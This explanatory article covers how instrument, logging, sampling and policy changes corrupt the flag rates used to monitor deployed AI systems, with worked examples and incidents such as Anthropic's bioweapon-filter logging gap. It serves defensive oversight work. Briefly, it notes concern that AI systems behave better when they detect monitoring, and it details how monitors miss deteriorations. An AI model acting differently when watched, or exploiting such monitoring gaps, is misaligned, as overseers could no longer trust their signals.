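# How instrument and logging changes corrupt the signals used to monitor AI systems

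## What a monitoring signal measures, and how a changed instrument misleads

Organisations keep measuring AI systems once they are in use to learn what they do with real users, because tests before release take place in controlled settings and the same system can give different outputs to the same input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "monitoring" for any tracking, evaluation or data collection once a system is at least partly in operation.

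Much of AI monitoring consists of watching a few numbers. An operator might chart the flag rate, which is the share of recorded conversations that checking software marks as a problem, and investigate when it rises. An oversight signal is a number or alert like this one that somebody uses to judge whether an AI system is behaving safely. A series of steps produces the signal, and engineers keep changing those steps by patching the logging software, installing a newer classifier or rewriting the instructions for human raters. Such changes can shift the number when the AI system's behavior is the same, or keep it steady when the behavior has got worse. Metrology, the science of measurement, has long dealt with the same problem in physical instruments, and AI monitoring can borrow much of its vocabulary.

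### From one conversation to a chart

A measuring chain is a single path that carries a signal from sensor to display. *3.10 measuring chain*, an entry in the international vocabulary that the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains, gives the example of measuring sound with a microphone, attenuator, filter, amplifier and voltmeter. AI monitoring also has a measuring chain, which is easiest to see by following one conversation along it.

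Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a former partner's email account, and after some coaxing the chatbot explains. The operator's policy forbids that answer, so the conversation is a true problem even if nobody finds out. Logging software writes the conversation to a database. If the software cuts off long conversations and the forbidden answer came late, the stored record looks harmless. In a large service, parts of the record may also be stored on different machines, and Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring.

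The service handles, say, two million conversations a week, and checking them all would cost too much. A sampling rule picks one in a hundred, or 20,000, including this one. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into categories, gives the conversation a score between 0 and 1, and any score above a cutoff gets a flag. Some operators instead use an AI judge, a language model that reads the conversation together with written instructions and returns a verdict. Small edits at this step can have large effects. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial systems that draft doctors' notes. Changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

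Human raters then read some of the flagged conversations, and ideally a few unflagged ones chosen at random, to check the classifier. The raters are instruments too, and they disagree with one another. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 71–77% agreement between expert clinicians who rated the chatbot's answers. Finally, a formula divides the number of conversations flagged that week by the number of recorded conversations in the sample, and the result becomes one point on a chart with a horizontal alarm line.

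An instrument here is anything that turns the system's behaviour into the signal, including the logging code, the sampling rule, the formula and the classifier. An operator who keeps no record of these parts loses traceability, the ability to trace a result to a stated reference through a documented chain of calibrations.

The chart shows a different quantity from the one the operator cares about. JCGM's *2.3 measurand* defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured", and according to an annotation to the entry, the quantity actually measured may be another one. Here the measurand is the true share of the two million conversations that break the policy, but the chart shows the share of sampled records that scored above a cutoff. Sometimes the act of measuring causes the difference, as in JCGM's example of a voltmeter that can lower the voltage of the battery it tests. Rao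 and colleagues report a similar worry about AI systems that behave better when they detect monitoring.

### Drift, and how people detect it

System drift is a real change over time in the AI system's behaviour or in how people use it. Instrument drift is a change over time in the instrument's readings of the same behaviour. JCGM's *4.21 instrumental drift* notes that such drift is unrelated to a change in the quantity being measured. In the electrical trades, the word suggests a gradual change, which Electropedia's *drift* (2001) describes as "generally slow". In AI monitoring, the term must also cover sudden changes, because a vendor can replace the model behind a judge overnight.

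Basic drift detection compares each week's flag rate with a baseline from a period when the system seemed healthy, and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to allow for chance. With 20,000 sampled conversations a week and a usual flag rate of 1.445%, random sampling moves the rate by about 0.08 percentage points (one standard error). A threshold three standard errors above the usual rate is about 1.70%, which healthy weeks will seldom exceed. A lower threshold catches smaller changes but causes more false alarms. Frequent checking with a test designed to be used once also causes more false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common way of monitoring an AI judge, which is to repeat a test at the 5% level with every new observation. This method raised an alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

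Operators often lack what they need for the first two steps. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's 2025 workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. Participants also complained of missing ground truth, meaning labels reliable enough to check a reading against. One participant said that people ignore the uncertainty of monitoring results altogether.

### The observation equation

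How far an instrument can distort the flag rate depends on its sensitivity, the share of true problems it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless items it leaves unflagged. Overall agreement with human experts is a poor substitute for these two measures, as Abou Mrad and colleagues show with a constructed case. Out of 100 notes, a judge misses five unsafe ones and wrongly flags five safe ones, so it agrees with clinicians on 90%. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, its sensitivity is also 90%, but if only five are unsafe, it is zero. They also cite a real evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system, in which AI judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, so their sensitivity was 11% at best.

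Let p be the true rate of problems among the conversations that reach the classifier. A flag can arise in two ways. The conversation is a problem and the classifier catches it, which happens in a share p × sensitivity of all cases. Or the conversation is harmless and the classifier flags it anyway, which happens in a share (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Since no conversation is both, the shares add:

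flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same equation for AI judges that mark answers right or wrong. There a "positive" is a correct answer where safety monitoring has a problem, but the algebra does not change. Collecting the terms in p gives a form that is easier to reason with:

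flag rate = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first term is the minimum flag rate, produced by false flags even when the system does nothing wrong. The bracketed factor in the second term, called Youden's J, determines how much the flag rate changes with the system's real behaviour.

If p = 0.5%, sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.99, the weekly sample of 20,000 contains 100 true problems and 19,900 harmless conversations. The classifier flags 90 of the problems and 199 of the harmless conversations. The flag rate is therefore 289 in 20,000, or 1.445%, which is nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flags are false. This happens even though the classifier is working properly, because there are so many harmless conversations that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the problems it catches.

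When problems are rare, the flag rate depends mostly on the classifier's specificity. A drop of one percentage point in specificity adds 0.995 points to the flag rate. The AI system's true problem rate would have to more than triple, from 0.5% to about 1.62%, to produce the same rise. Sensitivity has little effect, since a classifier that caught no problems at all but still misfired on harmless text would report a flag rate of about 1%.

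Real problems can be far rarer than 0.5%. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. At 0.01%, the example classifier would raise about 111 false flags for every true one. OpenAI compares detecting such rare messages to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also cautions that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably, and that its future figures may not be comparable with these.

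### A false alarm and a masked deterioration

Two changes from this baseline show how the signal can fail. The counts are for a weekly sample of 20,000.

| | Baseline | False alarm | Masked deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of problems, p | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| True problems flagged | 90 | 90 | 160 |
| True problems missed | 10 | 10 | 40 |
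| Harmless conversations flagged | 199 | 398 | 99 |
| Flag rate | 1.445% | 2.44% | 1.295% |

In the false alarm, an update makes the classifier slightly more likely to flag harmless text, perhaps crime fiction. Specificity falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, but the flag rate rises by more than two thirds, well above the 1.70% alarm line, even though the users and the chatbot are behaving exactly as before.

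Something like this happened in public with reports of child sexual abuse material. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, received 67,000 marked "Generative AI" in all of 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Newspapers and a press release for a Senate bill presented the jump as a surge in AI-generated abuse imagery. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that, about six months later, Bloomberg's reporters discovered that 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, which had scanned its AI training data for matches with known abuse images. Amazon said none involved AI-generated material. The company had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced many false matches. These were counts of reports, not a flag rate, so the equation does not apply to them directly. But adding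 a source with a loose threshold, whose reports were filed under an ambiguous checkbox, was enough to mislead people who saw only the total.

In the masked deterioration, the AI system's true problem rate doubles to 1% at about the same time as the operator installs a new classifier. The new classifier flags less harmless text by mistake (specificity 0.995) but also misses more real problems (sensitivity 0.80). The flag rate falls to 1.295%, which looks like a slight improvement. Either change alone would have been conspicuous. With the old classifier, the worse behaviour would have produced a flag rate of 1.89%, above the alarm line. With the new classifier and the old behaviour, the rate would have been 0.90%, a drop steep enough that somebody might have asked about it. An analyst who solved the equation for p with the old classifier's error rates would conclude that the true rate had fallen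 to 0.33%.

Masked deterioration is a more serious safety problem than a false alarm. A false alarm takes up staff time and may lead the operator to withdraw a healthy product, but staff will look at the conversations and have a fair chance of finding that nothing changed. Masked deterioration prompts no such check. Missed problems rise from 10 to 40 a week in the sample, which corresponds to a rise from 1,000 to 4,000 across the whole service, and they continue until a complaint or an incident reveals them. If the operator later recomputes the baseline from recent weeks, the new baseline will reflect the worse behaviour.

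Human review of the flagged conversations gives only limited protection. Raters who read every flag would confirm 160 problems, up from 90, which is a real clue that problems have become more common. But the share of correct flags would also rise from 31% to 62%, and a team that has just bought a better classifier could easily credit it for both increases. The raters would never see the 40 conversations the classifier missed. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a clinical counterpart in which clinicians' audits find more notes that omit follow-up instructions while the AI judge's scores hold steady.

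Over time, false alarms also lead to missed regressions, since a team that has investigated several may ignore the next one. Li describes a real regression that ships because someone dismissed the alarm as "just the judge".

### Why the final number cannot separate the causes

A drift detector that receives only the flag rate cannot distinguish a change in the system from a change in the classifier, because the flag rate depends on the true problem rate and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, all of which are unknown. A reading of 2.44% fits an unchanged system monitored by a classifier with a specificity of 0.98. It also fits an unchanged classifier and a true problem rate of about 1.62%, as well as countless combinations in between. A larger sample would only estimate the 2.44% more precisely, and a better statistical test on the same series could only show that something changed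 and when.

The problem is worse if the operator uses the changed instrument as the standard of truth. Li considers a monitor that uses a strong AI judge as the reference for a product's quality. When the vendor changes the judge, the monitor can report with high statistical confidence that the product has declined, even though the product is the same. To tell a change in the judge from a change in the product, the operator needs information from outside the series, such as new readings of items whose correct labels are already known.

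Replacing the AI system being monitored can change a classifier's error rates even if the classifier stays the same. The equation doesn't account for this because it treats sensitivity and specificity as constants. Lee and colleagues show that a correction based on them still works when the mix of material changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly correct. Fiedler tested how far error rates carry over from one AI system to another and found a case where they did not. When the model Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, Youden's J was 0.38 for one system's answers and 0.09, close to guessing, for another's.

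## Recording every step between the AI system and the reported number

The easiest evidence to collect from outside the series of flag rates is a record of which instruments produced each number and when they changed. The first step in making this record is to work back from the published number to the AI system, listing every piece of software, written rule and group of people that could shift the number.

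One inventory entry can cover many components. If the classifier is a hosted model, an outside provider runs it and the operator sends it text over the internet. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the components behind such a model's name as the weights, system prompts, retrieval components, misuse classifiers, inference settings, hardware and serving software, which providers update on their own schedules. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (Li and Plebani, 2026) adds parts that are often on the user's side, such as preprocessing code, thresholds and data interfaces. Every entry needs a named owner inside the operator's organisation. A vendor cannot take over that duty, because under NIST's traceability policy organisations are responsible for establishing the traceability of their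 own results.

### What traceability requires

JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability* defines a measurement result as traceable when a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" ties it to a reference, with each calibration adding some uncertainty.

The reference can be the practical realisation of a unit, a measurement procedure or a measurement standard, and its specification must include a date. "Our safety policy" is therefore too vague to be a reference, but "Version 3.2 of the privacy policy, as a panel of five experts applied it in January 2026" would be specific enough.

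A chain is unbroken if each step took its values from the step above, all the way back to the reference. That chain has been lost for medical tests of anti-Müllerian hormone, which helps doctors set doses in fertility treatment. Laboratories report the hormone in nanograms, but *Establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent for anti-Mullerian hormone* describes the origins of that nanogram as unclear, and test makers have since passed it from one test to the next using serum samples. An AI team creates a similar problem if it checks each new classifier only against its predecessor's flags. Even if the team finds good agreement at each of four replacements, nobody can say how the current flags relate to what an expert would call a violation.

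The last part of the definition, an uncertainty at each link, is probably the one that AI teams most often omit. JCGM notes that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is adequate or that there are no mistakes, so even with a complete chain, an operator can correctly trace a flag rate to a policy that is badly written.

"Traceability" can also mean the history of an item, which is a different record. In computing this history is called data lineage, and it covers where each piece of data came from and which programs processed it. Li and Plebani describe it as "an audit trail for computation". A lineage record could show that a conversation left a server at 14:02, lost its last 900 words to truncation, passed through classifier version 4.1 and scored 0.83. It would not show how often version 4.1 is wrong. An operator needs both records, because error rates for version 4.1 are of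 little use if nobody knows which weeks it ran.

### The chain behind a flag rate

The table sets out the chain for the weekly flag rate, from the reference down to the published figure.

| Link | What to write down | Uncertainty it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Policy definition | Version, date, full text, worked examples | Cases that the text does not settle |
| Expert-labelled reference items | Who labelled them, under which instructions, how they resolved disagreements | Wrong or disputed labels |
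| Anchor set | List of items, frozen labels, date and method of selection | Too few items, or items unlike current traffic |
| Classifier version and threshold | File hash or provider's model name, instructions, preprocessing, cutoff | Error in the estimated sensitivity and specificity |
| Sampling rule | Fraction, exclusions, method of random choice | Chance variation from week to week |
| Logging configuration | Software version, length limit, products and regions covered | Missing or shortened records |
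| Published number | Formula, code version, date of the data, person responsible | All of the above combined |

The first four rows are calibrations in the strict sense. Experts apply the policy to the reference items, the anchor set uses their labels, and the classifier's results on the anchor set give its sensitivity and specificity. Sampling and logging are branches off this chain, since they determine which conversations the classifier reads and in what state. JCGM allows for such branches and advises putting effort into each input in proportion to its contribution to the result.

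Suppose the example classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, is tested on an anchor set of 1,000 problems and 1,000 harmless conversations. The estimate of specificity then has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Solving the observation equation for the true problem rate turns this into an error of 0.35 points, on a true rate of only 0.5%. Chance in the weekly sample of 20,000 contributes about 0.1 points, and uncertainty in the sensitivity contributes less than 0.01. Spending more on a larger weekly sample would therefore do little to reduce the total error. To reduce the error from specificity to the level of the sampling error, the operator would need roughly 14,000 harmless anchor items.

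This error affects the level of the estimate more than its week-to-week movement, because every week's figure contains the same error until someone changes the classifier. The calculation also assumes that the labels are correct. Variance studies are needed to estimate how much error raters and repeated runs add.

### A change record for a model that somebody else runs

An operator running a classifier on its own machines can record a hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file. If the hash stays the same, the file has not changed. Providers of hosted models usually offer nothing equivalent. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then rolled it back within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the model kept its name throughout, so people who had evaluated it days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. A team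 using it as an AI judge would have had the same problem.

Recording a dated model name may not be enough to identify the configuration that produced a response. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 11,600 responses for each of six OpenAI model names, using the same prompt and settings each time. They recorded the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returns to identify the configuration behind a response. The four dated names, which are supposed to be pinned versions, each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated.

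A new code does not necessarily mean new behaviour, though. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 hosted endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of those 19, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, returned 129 codes in the later study. The two studies cover different months, and Chauvin and colleagues required strong evidence before counting a change. Still, I think most new codes probably reflect differences between servers that have little effect on the output. If operators opened a change record for every new code, they would soon stop reading the records.

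Chauvin and colleagues' check is simple enough to run alongside any hosted classifier that supports it. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token (a word or part of a word), and compared the probabilities the model gave to candidate tokens in one 24-hour window with those in the next. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year. Suspected changes averaged slightly under one per endpoint per year and occurred at seven of ten providers. No provider confirmed any. Of those the team contacted, two said they could not share details and two did not reply.

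The method needs an endpoint that returns probabilities, and 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's output. It uses prompts whose replies change when the model changes even slightly.

Either check shows only that something changed. The operator has to rerun the anchor set to learn whether the flags changed. The invented record below shows a rerun for the false alarm described earlier, in which specificity fell from 0.99 to 0.98.

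| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | 2026-031, opened 9 March 2026 by the monitoring engineer on duty |
| Signal affected | Weekly flag rate, privacy policy |
| Instrument | Classifier (hosted language model) |
| What changed | Unknown; the provider gave no notice and has not answered a query |
| How the operator noticed | Daily one-token check |
| Model name | Same dated name before and after |
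| Provider's configuration code | Varies daily; not informative |
| Settings under the operator's control | Instructions version 12, temperature 0, cutoff 0.80; all unchanged |
| Time of change | Between 02:00 on 6 March and 02:00 on 7 March (UTC) |
| Policy version | 3.2, unchanged |
| Anchor set | Version 5: 1,000 problems, 1,000 harmless; rerun on 9 March |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 before, 0.90 after |
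| Specificity | 0.99 before, 0.98 after; 10 harmless items newly flagged, none newly cleared |
| Expected effect | Flag rate rises from 1.445% to about 2.44% if the AI system is unchanged (standard error 0.4 points) |
| Decision | Keep the classifier; mark a series break at 7 March |
| Way back | None; the provider does not offer the earlier configuration |
| Evidence kept | All anchor-set outputs from both runs |
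| Approved by | Head of monitoring, 10 March 2026 |

The entry for newly flagged and newly cleared items helps distinguish a real change from chance. If the operator had used two different sets of 1,000 harmless items, a drop from 990 correct to 980 could easily be chance. With the same items, ten changes in one direction and none in the other would occur by chance about once in 500 times.

The "What changed" entry will probably remain "unknown". Ristea and Mavroudis propose that providers run models inside secure hardware that signs each response with proof of the configuration that produced it. This would supply the missing information, but it requires the provider's cooperation and a key-management infrastructure that does not yet exist for AI systems.

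### When the policy itself changes

A policy change needs a different kind of record. The measurand is the share of conversations that break the stated policy, so rewriting the policy changes the measurand even if every instrument stays the same.

No policy settles every case. JCGM calls the uncertainty that results from the "finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand" definitional uncertainty, and describes it as the practical minimum for any measurement of that measurand. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) uses the diameter of a bore as an example. The word "diameter" may be a sufficient definition for rough work. But a real hole is never perfectly round, so a precise gauge gives different diameters in different directions, and a better gauge will not settle which one the customer meant.

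Suppose the privacy policy forbids helping anyone get into another person's account, but doesn't say whether this applies to a parent accessing a young child's account or a widow accessing her late husband's. The weekly sample of 20,000 contains 100 clear violations and 20 of these unsettled cases. The true rate is 0.5% if the unsettled cases are allowed and 0.6% if they are violations, and no classifier can narrow that gap.

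Under version 4 of the policy, all 20 become violations. If the classifier was already flagging two of them, the number of flags stays at 289 and the charted flag rate stays at 1.445%. But the true violation rate is now 0.6%, and sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.77 (92 of 120), even though neither the classifier nor the chatbot's behavior has changed.

When an AI judge's instructions quote the policy, rewriting the policy changes both the quantity being measured (the measurand) and the instrument. To separate the two effects, the operator can ask experts to label the same stored conversations under the old text and the new. Differences in the correct labels come from the change in the measurand, while changes in the judge's verdicts on conversations whose labels stayed the same come from the change in the instrument. The operator should then give the new series its own name, relabel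 the reference items and estimate the judge's error rates again. Edits meant only to clarify the policy should get the same check, because JCGM notes that any change in descriptive detail leads to a different definitional uncertainty.

### The objection that harm has no unit

A calibration chain for length ends at the metre, but harm has no unit or physical standard, and the chain for a flag rate ends at a document that a company wrote. A critic could fairly say that borrowing the word "traceability" makes a set of opinions sound more precise than they are.

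Laboratory medicine has faced a version of this problem for decades. Theodorsson (2022), in *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020*, describes six calibration hierarchies that differ in the references available, some with no physical unit at the top. *WHO International Standards for antibodies to HPV6 HPV11 HPV31 HPV33 HPV45 HPV52* covers antibodies to six types of human papillomavirus, for which no agreed reference procedure exists. It describes the unit's value as arbitrary and not linked to the international system of units. A standard in the catalogue of ASN, Senegal's standards body, makes an agreed harmonisation protocol the highest level of traceability when there is neither a reference procedure nor a suitable reference material.

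The INR blood-clotting test, which doctors use to monitor patients on certain blood thinners, shows how much a measurement can depend on agreement. A laboratory adds a clotting agent to a patient's plasma, times how long it takes to clot, divides by the normal time and raises the result to a power that corrects for the agent's sensitivity. Too many clotting factors interact for anyone to derive the right answer from chemistry, so the reference is an agreed manual technique of tilting a tube, used with a particular World Health Organization preparation of the agent.

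van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement uncertainty of ISO 17511:2020 compliant and globally standardized PT/INR test results*, start from a total allowance of 10% and give a third of it to the laboratories at the top of the chain. With the new reference preparation, the median uncertainty there fell from 5.8% to 2.7%. They credit a harmonised technique, and the fact that laboratories calibrated the new preparation against only one earlier preparation but its predecessor against two. The figures come from expert laboratories and freeze-dried plasma, so the uncertainty for ordinary patients remains to be shown.

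A chain can therefore reduce error even when it ends in an agreement. But the comparison with AI monitoring is weaker than it looks, partly because INR is a number on a scale, while a policy label is a yes or a no. ISO 17511, the standard behind these hierarchies, excludes properties without magnitude. The catalogue entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists groupings such as "sick" and "healthy" among the exclusions.

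*Vocabulary on nominal property, examination, and related concepts for clinical laboratory sciences* (Nordin, Dybkaer and colleagues, 2018) partly fills this gap. It defines a counterpart of traceability for properties that have no size, such as blood group or the species of a bacterium. Under its definitions, references can rest on convention, and people can be calibrated too, such as a birdwatcher who has studied certified pictures and sounds. Calibrating a person this way is close to training raters on labelled examples.

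But Nordin and colleagues leave out yes/no values that people can order by size, and harm plausibly comes in degrees. They also express uncertainty as the fraction of results that differ from the reference. This fraction is a poor guide for rare problems because it combines missed problems with false flags. Even so, the draft fourth edition of the international vocabulary takes most of its expanded treatment of such properties from their work, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026).

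Li and Plebani take a stricter view, that expert labels are not automatically higher-order reference standards and that even a carefully curated dataset is not a certified reference material. One practical reason to agree is that a label depends on who read the conversation and when, whereas a batch of clotting agent acts on plasma regardless of what the laboratory staff believe. Laboratories in many countries can also use the same WHO preparation, while most AI operators write their own policies. A flag rate traceable to one company's policy can therefore support comparisons over time within that company, but it is little help in judging whether a competitor's chatbot is safer.

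Even a good reference item can mislead if instruments respond to it differently than to routine samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* that a reference material is commutable if the same amount of the measurand in it and in routine samples produces the same response in different measuring systems. The freeze-dried plasmas in the INR study were not commutable. One measured 2.25 with the old reference preparation and 1.84 with the new one, and the 95% intervals did not overlap.

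An anchor set can fail in the same way. If its items are short, tidy conversations from two years ago, a new classifier may match the old one on all of them and still behave differently on today's long, messy traffic. The operator should therefore also compare both classifiers on a fresh, expert-labelled sample of live conversations, and repeat the comparison whenever it replaces part of the anchor set.

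Tests for tumour DNA in blood have a similar problem, since many of the quantities involved lack accepted reference procedures and materials. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies* recommends tying measurements to a reference where possible, as with counts of molecules, and documenting the calibration steps and uncertainties from end to end. In AI monitoring, this is possible for the number of conversations that took place, the number that reached the log and the number that entered the sample.

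## Checking that the logs are complete

Logging is the first step in measurement, so every later instrument can use only the records that the logging software keeps. If a conversation is never logged, no classifier can flag it and no rater can correct the classifier. The damage depends more on which records are missing than on how many.

### When the missing conversations are the harmful ones

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a week, and 1,000 (0.1%) of them are harmful. Long conversations make up 10% of the traffic but 60% of the harmful conversations, perhaps because it takes many turns to get the chatbot to give a forbidden answer. An engineer then lowers the maximum size of a log entry, and the logging software starts rejecting long conversations. The log now holds 900,000 short conversations, 400 of them harmful. Even with a perfect classifier, the measured rate would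 be 0.044%, less than half the true rate.

If the software had dropped 10% of all conversations at random, about 900 harmful ones would remain among 900,000, and the rate would still be 0.1%. The only cost would be a little noise, since the standard error grows by about 5%. One formula covers both cases:

measured rate = true rate × (share of harmful conversations logged ÷ share of all conversations logged)

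The ratio in brackets is 0.4 ÷ 0.9 when the long conversations vanish, and 0.9 ÷ 0.9 when the loss is random.

An imperfect classifier makes the loss harder to see. With the sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.99 used earlier, the flag rate falls only from 1.089% to 1.040%, because most flags are false positives, which continue at almost the same rate. Chance moves the rate in a weekly sample of 20,000 by about 0.07 percentage points, so a drop of 0.05 points would not stand out, even though the number of logged conversations has fallen by 100,000.

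Statistical adjustment can't correct for missing records unless the operator knows something about them. They could all be harmless or all harmful, so the log alone is consistent with any true rate from 0.04% to 10.04%. Even a 1% loss leaves a range from roughly 0.1% to 1.1%, which is very wide for a harm this rare.

### What common logging changes do

| Change | Effect on the flag rate | How it happens |
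|---|---|---|
| Dropped records | Noise if the loss is random, otherwise bias | Long, slow or crashed conversations are often the first to go |
| Late records | Temporary bias | Long conversations arrive last, so the newest week looks cleaner until someone recomputes it |
| Truncated transcripts | Bias, usually downward | The record survives without its harmful ending |
| Altered sampling rate | Noise if it applies to all traffic; bias if it differs by group and the formula ignores this | The sample no longer has the same mix as the traffic |
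| Renamed field | Removes the signal, or biases it if only some servers change | A query for the old name finds nothing and reports no error |
| Changed unit | Bias | A rule for conversations over 600 seconds selects nearly all of them once the log uses milliseconds |
| Changed time zone | Little noise in a weekly rate; bias in daily rates if flags and conversations use different clocks | Records move across midnight |
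| Deduplication | Bias in either direction | Many copies of a harmful prompt, or of a harmless greeting, become one record |
| Shorter retention | None on the current rate; removes the signal from past weeks | Nobody can go back and score the old conversations |

Truncated records are harder to notice than missing ones because the number of records stays the same. If truncation cut off the harmful ending of every long conversation in the example, the classifier's sensitivity would drop from 0.90 to about 0.37, but the log would still hold 1,000,000 entries.

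Engineers often have good reasons to change a sampling rate, but the change can bias the measured rate of harmful conversations. Suppose the operator reads one conversation in 100, which gives 9,000 short conversations with about four harmful ones, and 1,000 long conversations with about six. To save money, an engineer cuts the rate for long conversations to one in 1,000. The sample then contains only 100 long conversations, with an average of 0.6 harmful ones, and the harmful share of the whole sample falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. Counting each short conversation 100 times and each long one 1,000 times removes the bias, and the estimated total of harmful conversations is 1,000, as it was before the change (4 × 100 + 0.6 × 1,000). But the standard error of that estimate rises from about 320 to 800, because each harmful long conversation in the sample now adds 1,000 to the total instead of 100.

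Real sampling schemes can be far more uneven. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, monitors its own staff's AI use at rates from 100% for some agent traffic to 0.02% for miscellaneous traffic, according to a security blogger's commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In an overall rate, each record sampled at 0.02% would need a weight of 5,000. Moving a product from one sampling group to another would change an unweighted rate even if nobody behaved differently.

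### Renamed fields in a telemetry standard

Many developers record what their AI applications do with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for logging and monitoring data, including the names of log fields. Its names for generative AI fields keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, calls version 1.37 the turning point. That version renamed the field "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name" and replaced the separate event for each message with three combined fields for system instructions, input messages and output messages. According to Greptime, the old events produced many small entries in long conversations, which made them hard to query.

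A monitoring job written for the old names might count conversations in one table and fetch their text from the per-message events. When half the servers move to the new version, the job still counts every conversation but finds no text for half of them. If the classifier treats empty text as harmless, the flag rate in the earlier example falls from 1.445% to 0.72%, which looks like an improvement. If the job skips conversations without text, the rate stays accurate only as long as the upgraded servers handle the same kind of traffic as the others, which is unlikely if a new agent product was the first to upgrade.

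The transition plan in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* gives some protection. Existing logging libraries should keep using the old conventions by default until a developer sets a variable to get the new ones. But that setting also turns the old ones off, so a team never has a period with both. A proposal for the web publishing system Drupal, *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, would instead write old and new names side by side until a later major release, so old queries would keep working while people rewrite them. This would take extra storage, and a query matching both names could count everything twice.

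A field can also have the right name and a misleading value. Under OpenTelemetry's older *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, a call to a Mistral model through OpenAI's client software has the value "openai". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warns that the provider recorded in the replacement field also "may differ from the actual model provider" and suggests checking the model names and server address as well. An operator comparing flag rates between providers could therefore blame the wrong company, and a test for missing fields would not catch the error.

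More renaming seems likely. OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions "Development", and its registry now marks the fields as moved to a separate repository. The software-monitoring company Sentry keeps its own list, *Gen_ai Attributes*, in which 12 of 51 fields are already deprecated.

### The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) describes a logging failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations that might help somebody build a biological weapon. During those eleven months, the classifiers did not protect its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate the answers.

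The fullest account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags. In Anthropic's words, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have been hired by one of those vendors.

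Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human turn from the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from contractors' red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers). Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

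That is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but the scan has its own error rate. The red-teaming transcripts could help estimate it, because many of them contain deliberately written harmful requests. The share of transcripts with such requests that the scan flagged would give its sensitivity for this kind of material.

The discovery also led Anthropic to revise the risk rating in its February report from very low to low. The original rating was made while the gap was still open, and the report left out the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. The revision concerns chemical and biological weapons of known types, according to ai.rud.is. The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings also went from very low to low in August, but for other reasons.

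A drift detector could not have found this gap. The gap began when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. Flags from the feedback platforms would have stayed at zero every week until Anthropic fixed the problem in April 2026, and the detector would have raised an alarm only then.

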